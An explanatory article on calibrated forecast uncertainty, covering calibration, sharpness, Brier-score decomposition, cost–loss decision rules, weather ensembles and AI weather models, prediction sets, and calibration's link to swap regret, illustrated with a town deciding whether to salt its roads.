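# Calibrated uncertainty in forecasts: how it changes decisions and how it helps to combine forecasts

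## Intervals, calibration and sharpness

A forecast is a statement about something nobody has observed yet, such as tomorrow's temperature, next year's inflation or the winner of an election. Many forecasters give only one number, or a yes or no. Others also state how sure they are, with a range or a probability. Their uncertainty is calibrated if the probabilities they state match how often the outcomes occur. Calibrated uncertainty helps people decide how much to guard against a forecast being wrong and how to combine several forecasts of the same thing.

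Weather forecasters did much of the early work, probably because they forecast every day and see the outcome the next. The US National Weather Service began giving the public probabilities of rain in 1965 (Murphy and Winkler, 1974, *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*). The practice later spread well beyond weather, and by the time Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) wrote *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, the Bank of England was giving its quarterly inflation forecast as a range of outcomes with probabilities.

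### From one number to a distribution

A forecaster who says that tomorrow night's lowest temperature will be 2°C has given a point forecast, a single number with no statement of how far off it may be. The likely error depends a good deal on how far ahead the forecast is made. The Met Office, Britain's national weather service, checked its forecasts of minimum temperature at around 120 sites in the winter of 2025/26. It found that 83% of forecasts made one day ahead came within 2°C of the observed value, compared with 58% of those made five days ahead. For spring 2026 it reports 86% and 59%.

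Using the winter record, the forecaster can turn a forecast of 2°C into a prediction interval, a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. Tomorrow night's low has an 83% probability of being between 0°C and 4°C. For a night five days away, the same range has a probability of only 58%, and a forecaster who wants 80% has to widen it to roughly −1°C to 5°C (assuming that the errors follow a bell curve).

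A predictive distribution is the fullest statement of a forecast's uncertainty, because it gives a probability to every possible value of the outcome. Anyone can use it to calculate an interval of any probability, or the probability of an event such as frost (a low below 0°C). With a point forecast of 2°C for tomorrow's low, frost requires a miss of more than 2°C on the cold side. Misses of more than 2°C happen 17% of the time, and if errors fall evenly on both sides, half of those are on the cold side, so the risk of frost is about 8%. For the same point forecast five days ahead, the risk is 21%.

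A range without a probability is little better than a single number. Murphy and Winkler give the example of a forecast that tomorrow's high will be between 70°F and 76°F. The forecaster may be almost certain of this in settled weather and think it has no more than a 50% chance in changeable weather, but the listener hears the same forecast both times.

### Calibration

*Verifying probabilistic forecasts* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2004) defines a method for forecasting probabilities as calibrated if events that it declares to have probability p occur with relative frequency p. For example, frost should follow on a fifth of all the evenings when a calibrated forecaster states a 20% chance of it. Meteorologists usually call this property reliability.

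The calibration of intervals is measured by coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside them. A forecaster's 80% intervals are calibrated if their coverage is 80%. In *Why Care About Forecasting?*, Hernandez and Ding give their Berkeley students an exercise with 80% intervals and warn them not to try to capture the right answer every time, because intervals that always contain it are too wide.

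Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, not of a single forecast. Fischhoff explains in *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, that if an expert gives an event a 70% chance and it does not happen, the outcome may surprise the expert but does not refute the forecast. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%.

Experienced people can meet this standard, at least in a field where they get quick feedback. Murphy and Winkler asked two forecasters in Denver for intervals on daily high and low temperatures. Each forecaster first named the temperature that the outcome was equally likely to fall above or below, then the value that split the lower half into two equally likely parts, then the value that split the lowest quarter in the same way. They then did the same for the upper half. These five answers gave a 50% interval and a 75% interval. Over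 132 forecasts, the 50% intervals contained 45.5% of the outcomes and the 75% intervals contained 73.5%. When Murphy and Winkler (1975) repeated the exercise in Milwaukee for *The Use of Credible Intervals in Temperature Forecasting*, the figures were 53.9% and 79.4%. The way of asking may matter, though. Two other Denver forecasters, who had to put a probability on a range of fixed width, were overconfident, giving probabilities well above the observed frequencies.

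### Why calibration is not enough

Suppose a town has frost on 30% of winter nights. A forecaster who states a 30% chance every evening, without looking at a weather map, is perfectly calibrated as long as the climate holds steady. But the forecasts are nearly useless, because they don't separate risky nights from safe ones. Simeone (2026) gives the general argument in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*. To test calibration, one groups the occasions that had the same forecast and compares that forecast with how often the event happened. Here all the occasions fall into one group, so the frequency within it is the overall frequency, which is what the forecaster stated. Bröcker remarks in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) that reliable forecasts are not hard to produce if they don't have to be informative.

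Meteorologists call this the climatological forecast. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, class it as ideal for someone who has no information about the particular day. Most forecasters have some information about the day, which this forecast doesn't use.

The climatological forecaster lacks sharpness, which is how narrow or decisive a forecast is, whether or not it is right. In Denver, Murphy and Winkler also built intervals from five years of past temperatures. On average, the 50% intervals were 14.83°F wide and the 75% intervals were 24.15°F wide. The forecasters' own intervals were 6.23°F and 11.67°F wide, so even their 75% intervals were narrower than the 50% intervals built from past temperatures.

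Gneiting and colleagues isolated the difference in a simulation. For each of 10,000 cases, they drew a number μ to represent everything a forecaster could know about the current state of the atmosphere. They then drew the outcome from a bell curve centered on μ with a standard deviation of 1. The ideal forecaster sees μ and forecasts that curve, while the climatological forecaster ignores μ and always forecasts the wider curve that describes all outcomes together.

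| Forecaster | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals | Width of 50% intervals | Width of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 51.2% | 90.0% | 1.35 | 3.29 |
| Climatological | 51.3% | 90.7% | 1.91 | 4.65 |

The two forecasters' intervals have the same coverage, but the climatological forecaster's are about 40% wider. Gneiting and colleagues therefore propose that forecasters should maximise sharpness subject to calibration. Calibration comes first because anyone can produce a sharp forecast by stating an interval a tenth of a degree wide. They also conjecture that a forecaster who fully achieves this aim has found the ideal forecast, but whether that holds depends on how strict a notion of calibration one uses. For the ordinary notion, they construct artificial cases in which a forecaster is calibrated and sharper than the ideal one.

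Even the ideal forecaster in the simulation has intervals of some width, because part of the uncertainty in a forecast comes from chance (aleatoric uncertainty), which remains however well the forecaster knows the situation. The rest comes from ignorance (epistemic uncertainty), for example from having only a few winters of records, and more data would reduce it.

### Checking calibration

For yes-or-no events the usual tool is a reliability table. The forecaster's record goes into groups by stated probability, and next to each stated probability stands the frequency with which the event followed. Here is an invented record of 100 winter nights in the town with 30 frosts:

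| Stated chance of frost | Nights | Frosts | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| 40% | 30 | 12 | 40% |
| 80% | 20 | 13 | 65% |

The stated 10% and 40% match the observed frequencies exactly. The forecaster looks overconfident on the nights with a stated 80%, but twenty nights is a small sample. Small samples also make it hard to check intervals, which is done by counting the outcomes that fall inside them.

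If a calibrated forecaster gives twenty 80% intervals, the expected number of hits is 20 × 0.8 = 16. If the outcomes are independent, the standard deviation is √(20 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 1.8, so counts from 14 to 18 are ordinary, and 13 or fewer will occur about 9% of the time by chance. A forecaster whose "80%" intervals contain the outcome only 65% of the time has a serious fault, but still scores 14 or more hits in about 40% of sets of twenty. With 200 intervals the two forecasters are easy to tell apart (160 hits expected against 130, with a standard deviation of 6 or 7). A smaller fault, such as 75% instead of 80%, takes about 250 intervals before the expected gap reaches two standard deviations. Real outcomes are often not independent. One cold spell can make a whole week of intervals miss, and the record then contains less evidence than its length suggests.

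A count of hits also uses only the two ends of each interval. When the forecaster has given whole distributions, the probability integral transform uses all of each one. For each night, it gives the percentile of the stated distribution at which the observed temperature fell. If the distribution was a bell curve around 2°C with a standard deviation of 1.5°C, and the low was 0.5°C, the outcome fell at about the 16th percentile. For a calibrated forecaster, these percentiles are spread evenly, with a tenth of the outcomes in each tenth of the distribution, so their histogram is flat. A U-shaped histogram usually comes from distributions that are too narrow, because too many outcomes land in the tails. A hump in the middle comes from distributions that are too wide, and a slope comes from forecasts that tend to be too high or too low.

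A histogram can be flat even when every forecast is wrong. Gneiting and colleagues reconstruct an example by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, in which a master forecaster assigns each forecast at random to one of three students. One student always centres the distribution half a unit too high, another half a unit too low, and the third makes it 30% too wide. These errors offset each other, so over 10,000 occasions the histogram looks flat and the 90% intervals cover 89.5% of the outcomes. Checking each student's forecasts separately would reveal the faults, so it is a good idea to check calibration within subgroups wherever the record is long enough.

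### Scoring calibration and sharpness together

Because a forecaster can pass every calibration check and still be of little use, comparisons between forecasters normally rest on a score that takes in both properties. The best known is the one that Brier (1950) proposed in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. In its present form for yes-or-no events, with p for the stated probability and y equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, it is the average squared difference over N forecasts:

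Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

Zero is perfect, and 1 is the score of someone who is always certain and always wrong. (Brier himself added up the squares for "rain" and for "no rain", so his figures are twice as large.)

Brier wanted to stop forecasters from "playing the system" by stating probabilities they did not believe in order to score better. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of frost is q but states p. The forecaster's expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Lower scores are better, and the choice of p affects only the first term, which is smallest when p = q, so the forecaster expects to do best by stating q. A scoring rule is called proper if forecasters expect to do best on it by stating the probabilities they believe. Some reasonable-looking scores are not proper. For example, if the penalty were the absolute difference between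 p and the outcome y, a forecaster who believed in a 30% chance of frost would expect to do best by stating 0%.

Brier scored ten real forecasts of rain from a period when it rained three times. The forecasts scored 0.19 on his doubled scale, where lower is better. Stating 30% every time would have scored 0.42. Ten cases are too few to prove much, but the climatological forecaster, who would pass a calibration check, scores much worse here.

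In 1973 Allan Murphy, of the Denver experiment, showed how to split the score into parts. Siegert restates the result in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*. Sort the forecasts into groups by stated probability, as in a reliability table. Write P for the stated probability in a group, w for the group's share of all forecasts, g for the frequency of the event within the group and f for its frequency overall. Then:

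Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability = Σ w(g − P)²

Resolution = Σ w(g − f)²

Uncertainty = f(1 − f)

The reliability term is a penalty for miscalibration, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores zero on it. The resolution term is a credit for sorting occasions into groups in which the event happens at different rates. The uncertainty term depends only on the events, and it is largest when they happen half the time. Resolution differs from sharpness, since a forecaster who announced 0% and 100% at random would be very sharp but have almost no resolution.

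For the 100 invented nights, uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Only the 80% group is miscalibrated, so reliability is 0.2 × (0.65 − 0.80)² = 0.0045. Resolution is 0.0475, which gives a score of 0.21 + 0.0045 − 0.0475 = 0.167. Overconfidence on the coldest nights raises the score much less than sorting the nights lowers it. The forecaster who always says 30% has zero for both reliability and resolution, and so scores 0.21.

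Reliability is also easier to improve than resolution. Zhu and Ebert point out that a statistician can correct reliability after the forecasts are made. Anyone who trusted the record above could read this forecaster's "80%" as 65% and lower the score to 0.1625. Such relabelling won't improve resolution, which requires better information or better use of it. Bröcker proved that every proper score splits in the same way.

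For a quantity such as temperature, the usual counterpart is the continuous ranked probability score. For any threshold, say 1°C, the predictive distribution implies a probability that the low will be at or below it, and the squared error of that probability can be calculated after the night is over, just as for frost. The score adds up these squared errors over all possible thresholds along the temperature scale. It is in degrees, and lower is better. For a point forecast it equals the distance between the forecast and the outcome, so point forecasts and full distributions can be compared directly. In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, the ideal forecaster averaged 0.56, Hamill's forecaster 0.61 and the climatological forecaster 0.78. A forecaster who knew μ but gave it only as a point forecast would average about 0.80, no better than the climatological forecaster, who knew nothing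 about the day but gave a distribution that reflected that uncertainty.

Better scores also mean smaller losses for people who act on the forecasts, though how much smaller depends on their costs. A score means little without a comparison, and a weak comparison can make forecasts look better than they are. Siegert scored 27 years of forecasts of European summer temperature, made each spring, and found an average score of 0.138°C. Recalibrating them improved this only to 0.136°C, so they had little miscalibration to remove. European summers were warming over those years, which made the long-run record an easy forecast to beat. It scored 0.22°C, while a simple forecast based on the previous summer scored 0.18°C. The resolution of the spring forecasts fell by nearly half when they were compared with that simple forecast instead of the long-run record.

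## How the spread of a forecast changes the best action

Suppose it costs a town £10,000 to salt its roads in the evening, and frost on unsalted roads costs it £100,000 in accidents and delays. Tonight's forecast low is 2°C. A council that looks only at this number expects no frost and doesn't salt. Whether that is the right decision depends on the forecast's spread, meaning how much the actual low is likely to differ from 2°C.

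### The cost–loss rule

Write C for the cost of protection, L for the loss that it prevents, and p for the probability of the harmful event. Protecting costs C whatever happens. Not protecting costs L with probability p and nothing otherwise, which averages pL. So protecting is cheaper on average when C < pL, or

p > C/L

For the town, the threshold is 10/100, or 10%. If forecast errors follow a bell curve, the standard deviation of the error settles the matter:

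| Standard deviation | Chance of frost | Average cost without salt | Cost of salting | Cheaper action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1°C | 2.3% | 2.3 | 10 | Don't salt |
| 3°C | 25% | 25 | 10 | Salt |

The point forecast is 2°C on both nights, but salting is the better choice only on the more uncertain one. It becomes the better choice once the standard deviation exceeds about 1.6°C, where the chance of frost is 10%. If the council never salts when the forecast is 2°C, it loses an average of 15 on each of the more uncertain nights. If it always salts, it wastes almost 8 on each of the less uncertain nights. All of this assumes that the stated spread is correct.

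A wider spread does not always justify more caution. When forecast errors are symmetric, it moves the probability of frost closer to 50%, whether that probability started above or below. A grower for whom protection costs 90% of the possible loss should protect only when the probability of frost is above 90%. With a forecast low of −2°C and a standard deviation of 1°C, the probability is 98% and the grower should protect. If the standard deviation is 3°C, the probability falls to 75% and the grower should not. At a forecast low of +2°C, the probability of frost is below 50% for any spread, so the spread can't change the decision of a grower whose threshold is above 50%.

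A stated spread is most useful when it changes from one night to the next. If the spread were the same every night, the town could learn a safety margin from experience and would not need anyone to state the spread. With a standard deviation of 1°C, for example, it should salt whenever the forecast low is below 1.3°C. With a standard deviation of 3°C, the threshold rises to 3.8°C.

Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces the rule to a 1922 paper by Anders Ångström and shows that it still holds in more complicated cases. If salt prevents only half of the loss, the threshold becomes the cost divided by the preventable loss, or 10/50 = 20%. If the council could not easily absorb a loss of 100, it may reasonably salt at a probability below 10%, paying a little more on average to suffer the large loss less often. Richardson expects most users to be averse to risk in this way.

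Few studies have measured real cost–loss ratios, but the ratios Richardson collects are low: 0.125 for winter road-gritting, 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for protecting orchards and 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft. People in these situations should often take precautions against an event that probably won't happen, which is hard to justify from a forecast that gives only the most likely outcome.

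### How much to stock

Many decisions are about an amount rather than a yes or no. Suppose a shop has to order before it knows the demand. Each unit it is short costs it 3 in lost profit, and each unit it fails to sell costs it 1. Should it order one more unit than the q it already has in mind? Write F for the probability that demand is q or less. The extra unit saves 3 with probability 1 − F and costs 1 with probability F, so it is worth ordering as long as

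3(1 − F) > F

which holds until F reaches 3/4. The shop should therefore stock the 75th percentile of demand. In general, with a cost u for each unit short and a cost o for each unit over, the best stock is the percentile u/(u + o). This is the cost–loss rule applied to one unit at a time: the shop keeps adding units until the chance of needing the next one drops to 25%.

If demand follows a bell curve with a mean of 100, the 75th percentile is 0.67 standard deviations above the mean. The shop should stock 107 units if the standard deviation is 10, and 120 if it is 30. A fishmonger for whom waste costs three times as much as a missed sale should stock the 25th percentile, which is 93 units for the smaller standard deviation and 80 for the larger. A wider spread moves the best order further from the mean, toward the cheaper mistake.

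With a standard deviation of 30, an order of 120 costs the shop an average of 38 in shortages and leftovers, compared with 48 for an order of 100. With a standard deviation of 10, the best order costs about 13 on average, compared with 16 for an order of 100. Taking the spread into account saves a fifth in both cases. But the best order costs three times as much when the standard deviation is three times as large, so the shop also gains from a more accurate forecast.

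### When the spread makes no difference

Now suppose that too much and too little are equally bad, and that the cost grows with the square of the miss. If the outcome has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected cost of aiming at a is

(a − μ)² + σ²

The choice of a affects only the first term, so the best choice is the mean. A larger σ raises the expected loss but doesn't change the best action. Economists call this certainty equivalence, because the decision-maker can act as if the outcome were certain to equal the mean. In the 1950s Herbert Simon and Henri Theil extended the result to plans over many periods, assuming a quadratic loss, a linear system, and random errors that are added to the outcome.

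If the uncertainty is instead about how strongly an action works, the result fails even with squared loss. Suppose someone wants to raise a quantity by 10, and each unit of effort raises it by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Ten units would hit the target on average, but each unit also adds to the uncertainty. With a units of effort, the expected squared miss is (a − 10)² + 0.25a², which is smallest at a = 8. So it is better to do somewhat less than if the effect were known to equal its average.

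The mean can also mislead when the decision depends on something calculated from the forecast. If a wind of 10 metres per second is equally likely to come from the east or the west, the speed calculated from the mean wind is zero, but the actual speed will be 10 either way. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023), a paper on the AI weather model of the same name, reports this problem in an earlier AI model, GraphCast. GraphCast was trained to minimise squared error, so its forecasts were close to the mean of the possible weather states, and the wind speeds calculated from them were much too low. The GenCast model produces many separate possible states, and the bias almost disappears when the speed is calculated for each state before averaging.

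The spread also makes no difference when one action is best over the whole range of plausible outcomes. If the forecast low is 15°C, no plausible error would bring frost, so frost protection is unnecessary. A doctor who would prescribe the same antibiotic for either of two likely infections doesn't need the odds between them. A quick test is to work out the best action at both ends of a generous range and in between. If it is the same throughout, a better estimate of the uncertainty won't change the decision.

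### What probabilities are worth to different users

A forecaster who serves many people can't choose one threshold that suits them all. *On the Economic Value of Ensemble Based Weather Forecasts* (Zhu, Toth and colleagues, 2001) gives the example of two farmers in a place with frost on 20% of nights, one with a cost–loss ratio of 5% and the other with a ratio of 90%. If frost follows 80% of the forecasts of "frost" and 10% of the forecasts of "no frost", the forecasts are fairly accurate but useless to both farmers. The first should protect the crop after either forecast, because even 10% is above 5%, and the second should never protect it, because even 80% is below 90%.

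To compare forecasts, meteorologists measure the saving against two benchmarks. The lower one is the cheaper of two fixed habits, always protecting or never protecting. The upper one is a perfect forecast, with which the user pays for protection only when the event is coming. The relative economic value of a forecast is the share of the gap between them that it closes:

Value = (cost of best fixed habit − cost using the forecast) / (cost of best fixed habit − cost with perfect forecasts)

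The invented record of 100 winter nights from the previous section (5 frosts in 50 nights at a stated 10%, 12 in 30 at 40%, and 13 in 20 at 80%) shows how this works. Suppose that a second forecaster has the same information but announces "frost" only when the chance is above 50%, and "no frost" otherwise. The table gives total costs for users who lose 100 in each frost without protection:

| Cost of protection | Best fixed habit | Following yes or no | Acting on probabilities | Perfect forecasts | Value of yes or no | Value of probabilities |
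|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,900 | 1,000 | 300 | −129% | 0% |
| 20 | 2,000 | 2,100 | 1,500 | 600 | −7% | 36% |
| 30 | 3,000 | 2,300 | 2,000 | 900 | 33% | 48% |
| 50 | 3,000 | 2,700 | 2,700 | 1,500 | 20% | 20% |

Users with a cost of 50 do equally well with either forecast, because the yes-or-no forecaster happens to use their threshold. Users with a cost of 20 would do better to protect every night than to follow the yes-or-no forecast, although the same information is worth 36% to them when given as probabilities. The town, with its cost of 10, gains nothing even from the probabilities, because this forecaster never states a chance below 10% and so the town never has a clear reason to skip the salt.

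### Evidence from weather ensembles

Weather centres usually get their probabilities from an ensemble, which is a set of runs of a weather model from slightly different starting conditions. If frost occurs in 10 of 50 runs, they put its probability at 20%. For years the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) ran an ensemble alongside a single forecast on a finer grid, so the two could be compared directly.

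In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson (2014) compared ensemble and single forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in a day over Europe in the summer of 2014. At four and six days ahead, the ensemble had more value at every cost–loss ratio. The single forecast had no value for users with low or high ratios, who would have done better by always or never taking precautions.

That comparison mixes the effect of having probabilities with the effect of a different grid. It is cleaner to compare the ensemble with a single run of the same model, as Richardson did for forecasts of more than 1 mm of rain, made five days ahead in the winter of 2001–02. With the single run, users with ratios near 0.3 got up to 40% of the value of perfect forecasts, while those with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 got nothing. With the ensemble, all users gained more, and a much wider range of them gained something.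 In an earlier paper, *Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF ensemble prediction system*, Richardson (2000) judged the extra benefit equivalent to many years of work on improving the model.

Users have to choose the right threshold to get this benefit. In *Obtaining economic value from the EPS*, Richardson examined forecasts from early 1998 of unusually warm weather six days ahead. He found that a user with a ratio of 0.1 would get 40% of the value of perfect forecasts by acting at a probability of 10%, but nothing by waiting for a probability above 50%.

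The American results are similar, with an exception at short range. Zhu and colleagues compared a 14-member ensemble with a single forecast on a finer grid that took about as much computing. They forecast the height of a pressure level in the upper air from April to June 1999, and adjusted the ensemble's probabilities using data from that February. One day ahead, users with ratios between about 0.2 and 0.5 were better off with the single forecast. By five days ahead, almost all users were better off with the ensemble. The ensemble did badly at very low ratios because 14 runs cannot show a risk smaller than one run in 14.

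The fairest test of an ensemble may be whether it improves on a single forecast with a distribution of past errors attached, since anyone can produce one of those. Zhu and colleagues cite several studies in which it did, at least from about four days ahead. They think the main reason is that an ensemble can show which days are predictable, whereas a distribution of past errors mostly reflects the average day. Palmer and Richardson also report that attaching past errors improved ECMWF's single forecast, but that the ensemble was still better in the medium range.

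ECMWF no longer has to choose between a finer grid and an ensemble. According to its *Plans for high-resolution forecast (HRES) and ensemble forecast (ENS) control run*, every ensemble member has used the same 9 km grid as the single forecast since June 2023. In May 2026, ECMWF announced that it had removed the duplication between the single forecast and the ensemble's unperturbed run (ECMWF, 2026).

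Many AI weather models give a single forecast. Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, turned one of these, Aardvark Weather, into an ensemble of 49 forecasts by adding randomness at two stages of the model. The highest value any user could get from forecasts of unusually high or low temperature, wind and pressure ten days ahead rose from 0.07 to 0.32, on a scale where 1 is the value of a perfect forecast. Some of this gain may not come from the stated uncertainty, since the extra training also made the average forecast 11% more accurate.

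All of these figures are potential values, which assume that users know their costs, apply the right threshold and choose only between protecting and not protecting. The Australian research centre CAWCR warns that the actual value may be lower, for example if conditions change or a user has estimated the threshold from too few cases.

### The Brier score as an average over users

In 1966 Allan Murphy found an exact link between the Brier score and economic value. Imagine users who each lose 1 if the event catches them unprotected, with protection costs c spread evenly between 0 and 1. As in the Brier score, p is the stated probability and y is the outcome (1 or 0). Users with c below p protect themselves, and their costs add up to p²/2. The rest, a share 1 − p of all users, lose 1 if the event happens, for a total of (1 − p)y. With perfect forecasts, everyone would pay c when the event happened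 and nothing otherwise, for a total of y/2. The extra cost of using the actual forecast is therefore

p²/2 + (1 − p)y − y/2 = (p − y)²/2

(The last step uses y² = y, which holds because y is either 0 or 1.) So averaged over these users, the cost of not having perfect forecasts is half the Brier score.

The Brier skill score is the proportion by which a forecaster's Brier score is lower than that of always stating the long-run frequency. It therefore equals the share of the possible savings that these users achieve together. For the 100 nights, where the long-run frequency is 30%, it is 1 − 0.167/0.21, or about 20%. Palmer and Richardson extend this to quantities such as rainfall by averaging over all thresholds as well as all users, which gives the continuous ranked probability skill score. By that measure, the potential value of ECMWF's ensemble doubled in the 15 years to 2014.

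Real users' cost–loss ratios are probably not spread evenly, though. If most are low, the Brier skill score can greatly understate what users gain from forecasts of rare events. Richardson looked at forecasts of more than 20 mm of rain in a day, which happened on 2% of occasions. The Brier skill score was only 0.06, but the users who benefited most, those with very low ratios, got about 60% of the value of perfect forecasts.

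The best ensemble size also depends on how users' cost-loss ratios are distributed. Richardson found little gain beyond about 50 members when the ratios were evenly spread, but several hundred could be worthwhile for users with low ratios facing rare events. The choice between good ensembles can also matter a lot to such users. For a heatwave of a kind expected once in several years, where preparing costs a twentieth of the loss it would avert, Price and colleagues found that GenCast's ensemble had 1.9 times the value of ECMWF's one day ahead.

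### Prediction sets and guaranteed outcomes

The rules so far minimise average cost. Simeone shows that a decision-maker who knows the true distribution of the outcome given the observations needs nothing else from the observations to do this. A simple problem may need only part of that distribution, such as the chance of frost. A prediction interval is usually not enough. If a 90% interval for tonight's low runs from 0.4°C to 3.6°C, the chance of frost could be anywhere from 0% to 10%, because the interval doesn't show how much of the remaining 10% falls below freezing.

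Some people care less about the average cost than about a limit they can rely on. They may want the action with the lowest cost ceiling that will hold with 90% probability. (In finance this ceiling is called the value at risk.) A prediction set, which is like a prediction interval but can be any set of outcomes, is enough for them to choose an action. They find the highest cost of each action within the set, then pick the action whose highest cost is lowest.

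Let S be a set that contains the outcome with at least 90% probability, and let v be the largest loss the chosen action can cause when the outcome is in S. The loss is at most v whenever the outcome falls in S, so it is at most v with at least 90% probability. This holds for any shape of the distribution, inside or outside S.

A badly chosen set can make the guarantee needlessly weak. Suppose the town's forecast is 2°C with a standard deviation of 1.4°C. The central 90% interval, from −0.3°C to 4.3°C, includes frost, so under the worst-case rule the town salts and is guaranteed a cost of no more than 10. But "anything above zero" is also a valid set, with a probability of 92%. Using this set, the town doesn't salt and is guaranteed a cost of zero, at the same 90% level.

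With the right prediction set, the worst-case rule gives a guarantee at least as good as any other way of choosing an action. Suppose an action keeps the user's loss within some limit with 90% probability. The outcomes for which it does so form a set with at least 90% probability, and applying the worst-case rule to that set gives a guarantee at least as good. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for users who face many different cases. It also shows that if users know only the sets and their coverage, no other rule does better in the worst case (for error rates below 50%). However, the right set depends on how much each user would lose under each outcome, so one published interval can't be the best for everyone.

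In practice, the coverage guarantee usually holds only on average over cases. Conformal prediction, a method that builds such sets from past data without assuming a particular distribution, can guarantee 90% coverage over all of a hospital's patients. But coverage could be 95% for the four-fifths of patients who are easy to diagnose and only 70% for the rest. Kiyani and colleagues note that their results extend to separate guarantees for groups chosen in advance.

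A guaranteed ceiling on cost also doesn't show how high the cost could be if the guarantee fails, as Simeone points out. If frost has a probability of 9%, a town that wants a 90% guarantee won't salt, even if ice would cost it 10,000. Someone minimising the average cost would salt, because the average is 900 without salt and 10 with it. One remedy is to compare the average costs over the worst tenth of cases, which here are 9,000 without salt and 10 with it. This calculation requires information about the outcomes outside the 90% set.

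### Waiting, hedging and buying information

Before deciding whether to salt, the town may be able to pay for more information, for example from sensors in the road. If the sensors showed for certain whether the roads would freeze, the town would salt only on icy nights, at an average cost of 10p. Without them, its average cost is 10 or 100p, whichever is less. The information is worth the difference, which is 2.3 − 0.2, or about 2, on the night with a 2.3% chance of frost, and 10 − 2.5, or 7.5, on the night with a 25% chance.

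Knowing whether there will be frost is worth most when the probability of frost is 10%, where it is worth 9. At 50%, where frost is most uncertain, it is worth only 5. Information is worth most when the decision is close, because the town then stands to save most by changing its decision.

The same calculation applies to waiting. Suppose that keeping the crew on call until midnight costs 4, and that by then the town will know whether frost is coming and can salt only if it is. On the 25% night, waiting costs an average of 4 + 0.25 × 10 = 6.5, which is better than salting now for 10. On the 2.3% night, waiting costs an average of 4.2, and the town should send the crew home. Waiting is the best choice for any probability between about 4% and 60%. So even when the forecast is too uncertain for a confident decision, the town can use the probability to decide whether to wait. Simeone treats abstaining,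 or passing a case to a person or a larger AI model, as one more action with its own cost, and the same calculation applies.

Hedging means taking part of the protective action. If salting half the roads costs half as much and prevents half the loss, it is never better on average than the better of salting all the roads and salting none. Hedging can be the best choice when the first part of the protection prevents more loss per unit of cost than the rest. Suppose salting all the roads costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100, while salting only the main roads costs 5 and prevents three-quarters of that loss. Then the town should do nothing if the chance of frost is below 6.7%, salt the main roads if it is between 6.7% and 20%, and salt all the roads if it is higher. If the forecast is 2°C, the town should salt no roads when the standard deviation is 1°C, the main roads when it is 2°C (a 16% chance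 of frost), and all the roads when it is 3°C.

A wide spread is a reason to wait only if it will shrink while there is still time to act. For tropical cyclones, it often does. Price and colleagues show that GenCast's predicted tracks for Typhoon Hagibis, which struck Japan in October 2019, covered a wide range of paths seven days before landfall but only a small range one day before. A city that needs one day to evacuate could have waited for most of that narrowing, but a city that needs five days would have had to decide while the range was still wide.

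## What calibration guarantees, and what miscalibration costs

So far, the town's decisions have relied on the forecaster stating the correct spread. Suppose the forecast low is 2°C and the forecaster states a standard deviation of 1°C when the true figure is 3°C. The town then puts the chance of frost at 2.3% instead of 25% and leaves the roads unsalted, a mistake that costs it an average of £15,000 a night. If the forecaster instead states 3°C when the true figure is 1°C, the town salts the roads and wastes an average of almost £8,000 a night.

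Underconfidence can be the more expensive error. If salt cost 15 instead of 10, the same two errors would cost 10 for overconfidence and almost 13 for underconfidence. Many errors cost nothing because they don't change the decision. If a forecaster states a standard deviation of 2°C when it is really 3°C, the stated chance of frost is 16% instead of 25%, but the town salts either way because both are above its threshold of 10%.

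Write p for the stated probability, q for the frequency with which the event actually follows, L for the loss, and c for the user's threshold (the cost of protection divided by L). Someone who takes the forecast at face value is harmed by miscalibration only if c lies between p and q. The average harm on each such occasion is then

L × |q − c|

For the overconfident forecaster above, this is 100 × (0.25 − 0.10) = 15. The average over users with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1 is L(p − q)²/2, which is L times half the reliability term of the Brier score. But the harm is concentrated on a few users. In the invented record of 100 nights, frost followed only 65% of the forecasts of 80%, which hurts only users with thresholds between 65% and 80%. One of them might pay 70 for protection against an average loss of 65.

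### Calibration and regret

That user could look back over the record and see that they would do better to leave the crop unprotected whenever the forecaster states 80%. Forecasts of a yes-or-no event are calibrated exactly when no user, whatever their stakes, could do better on average with a fixed rule like this, which replaces their best response to a forecast with another action. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces this result to Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra in 1997.

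The proof is short for users who can only protect or not protect. Suppose first that the forecasts are calibrated. A user with threshold c protects the crop whenever the stated probability is above c. Frost follows these forecasts as often as stated, so its frequency is also above c and protection is justified. By the same argument, leaving the crop unprotected is right whenever the stated probability is below c, so replacing the stated probabilities with other numbers cannot improve the user's decisions.

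If the forecasts are not calibrated, then for some stated probability p, frost occurs with a different frequency q. Any possible user whose threshold lies between p and q would do better on average by taking the other action whenever the forecaster states p.

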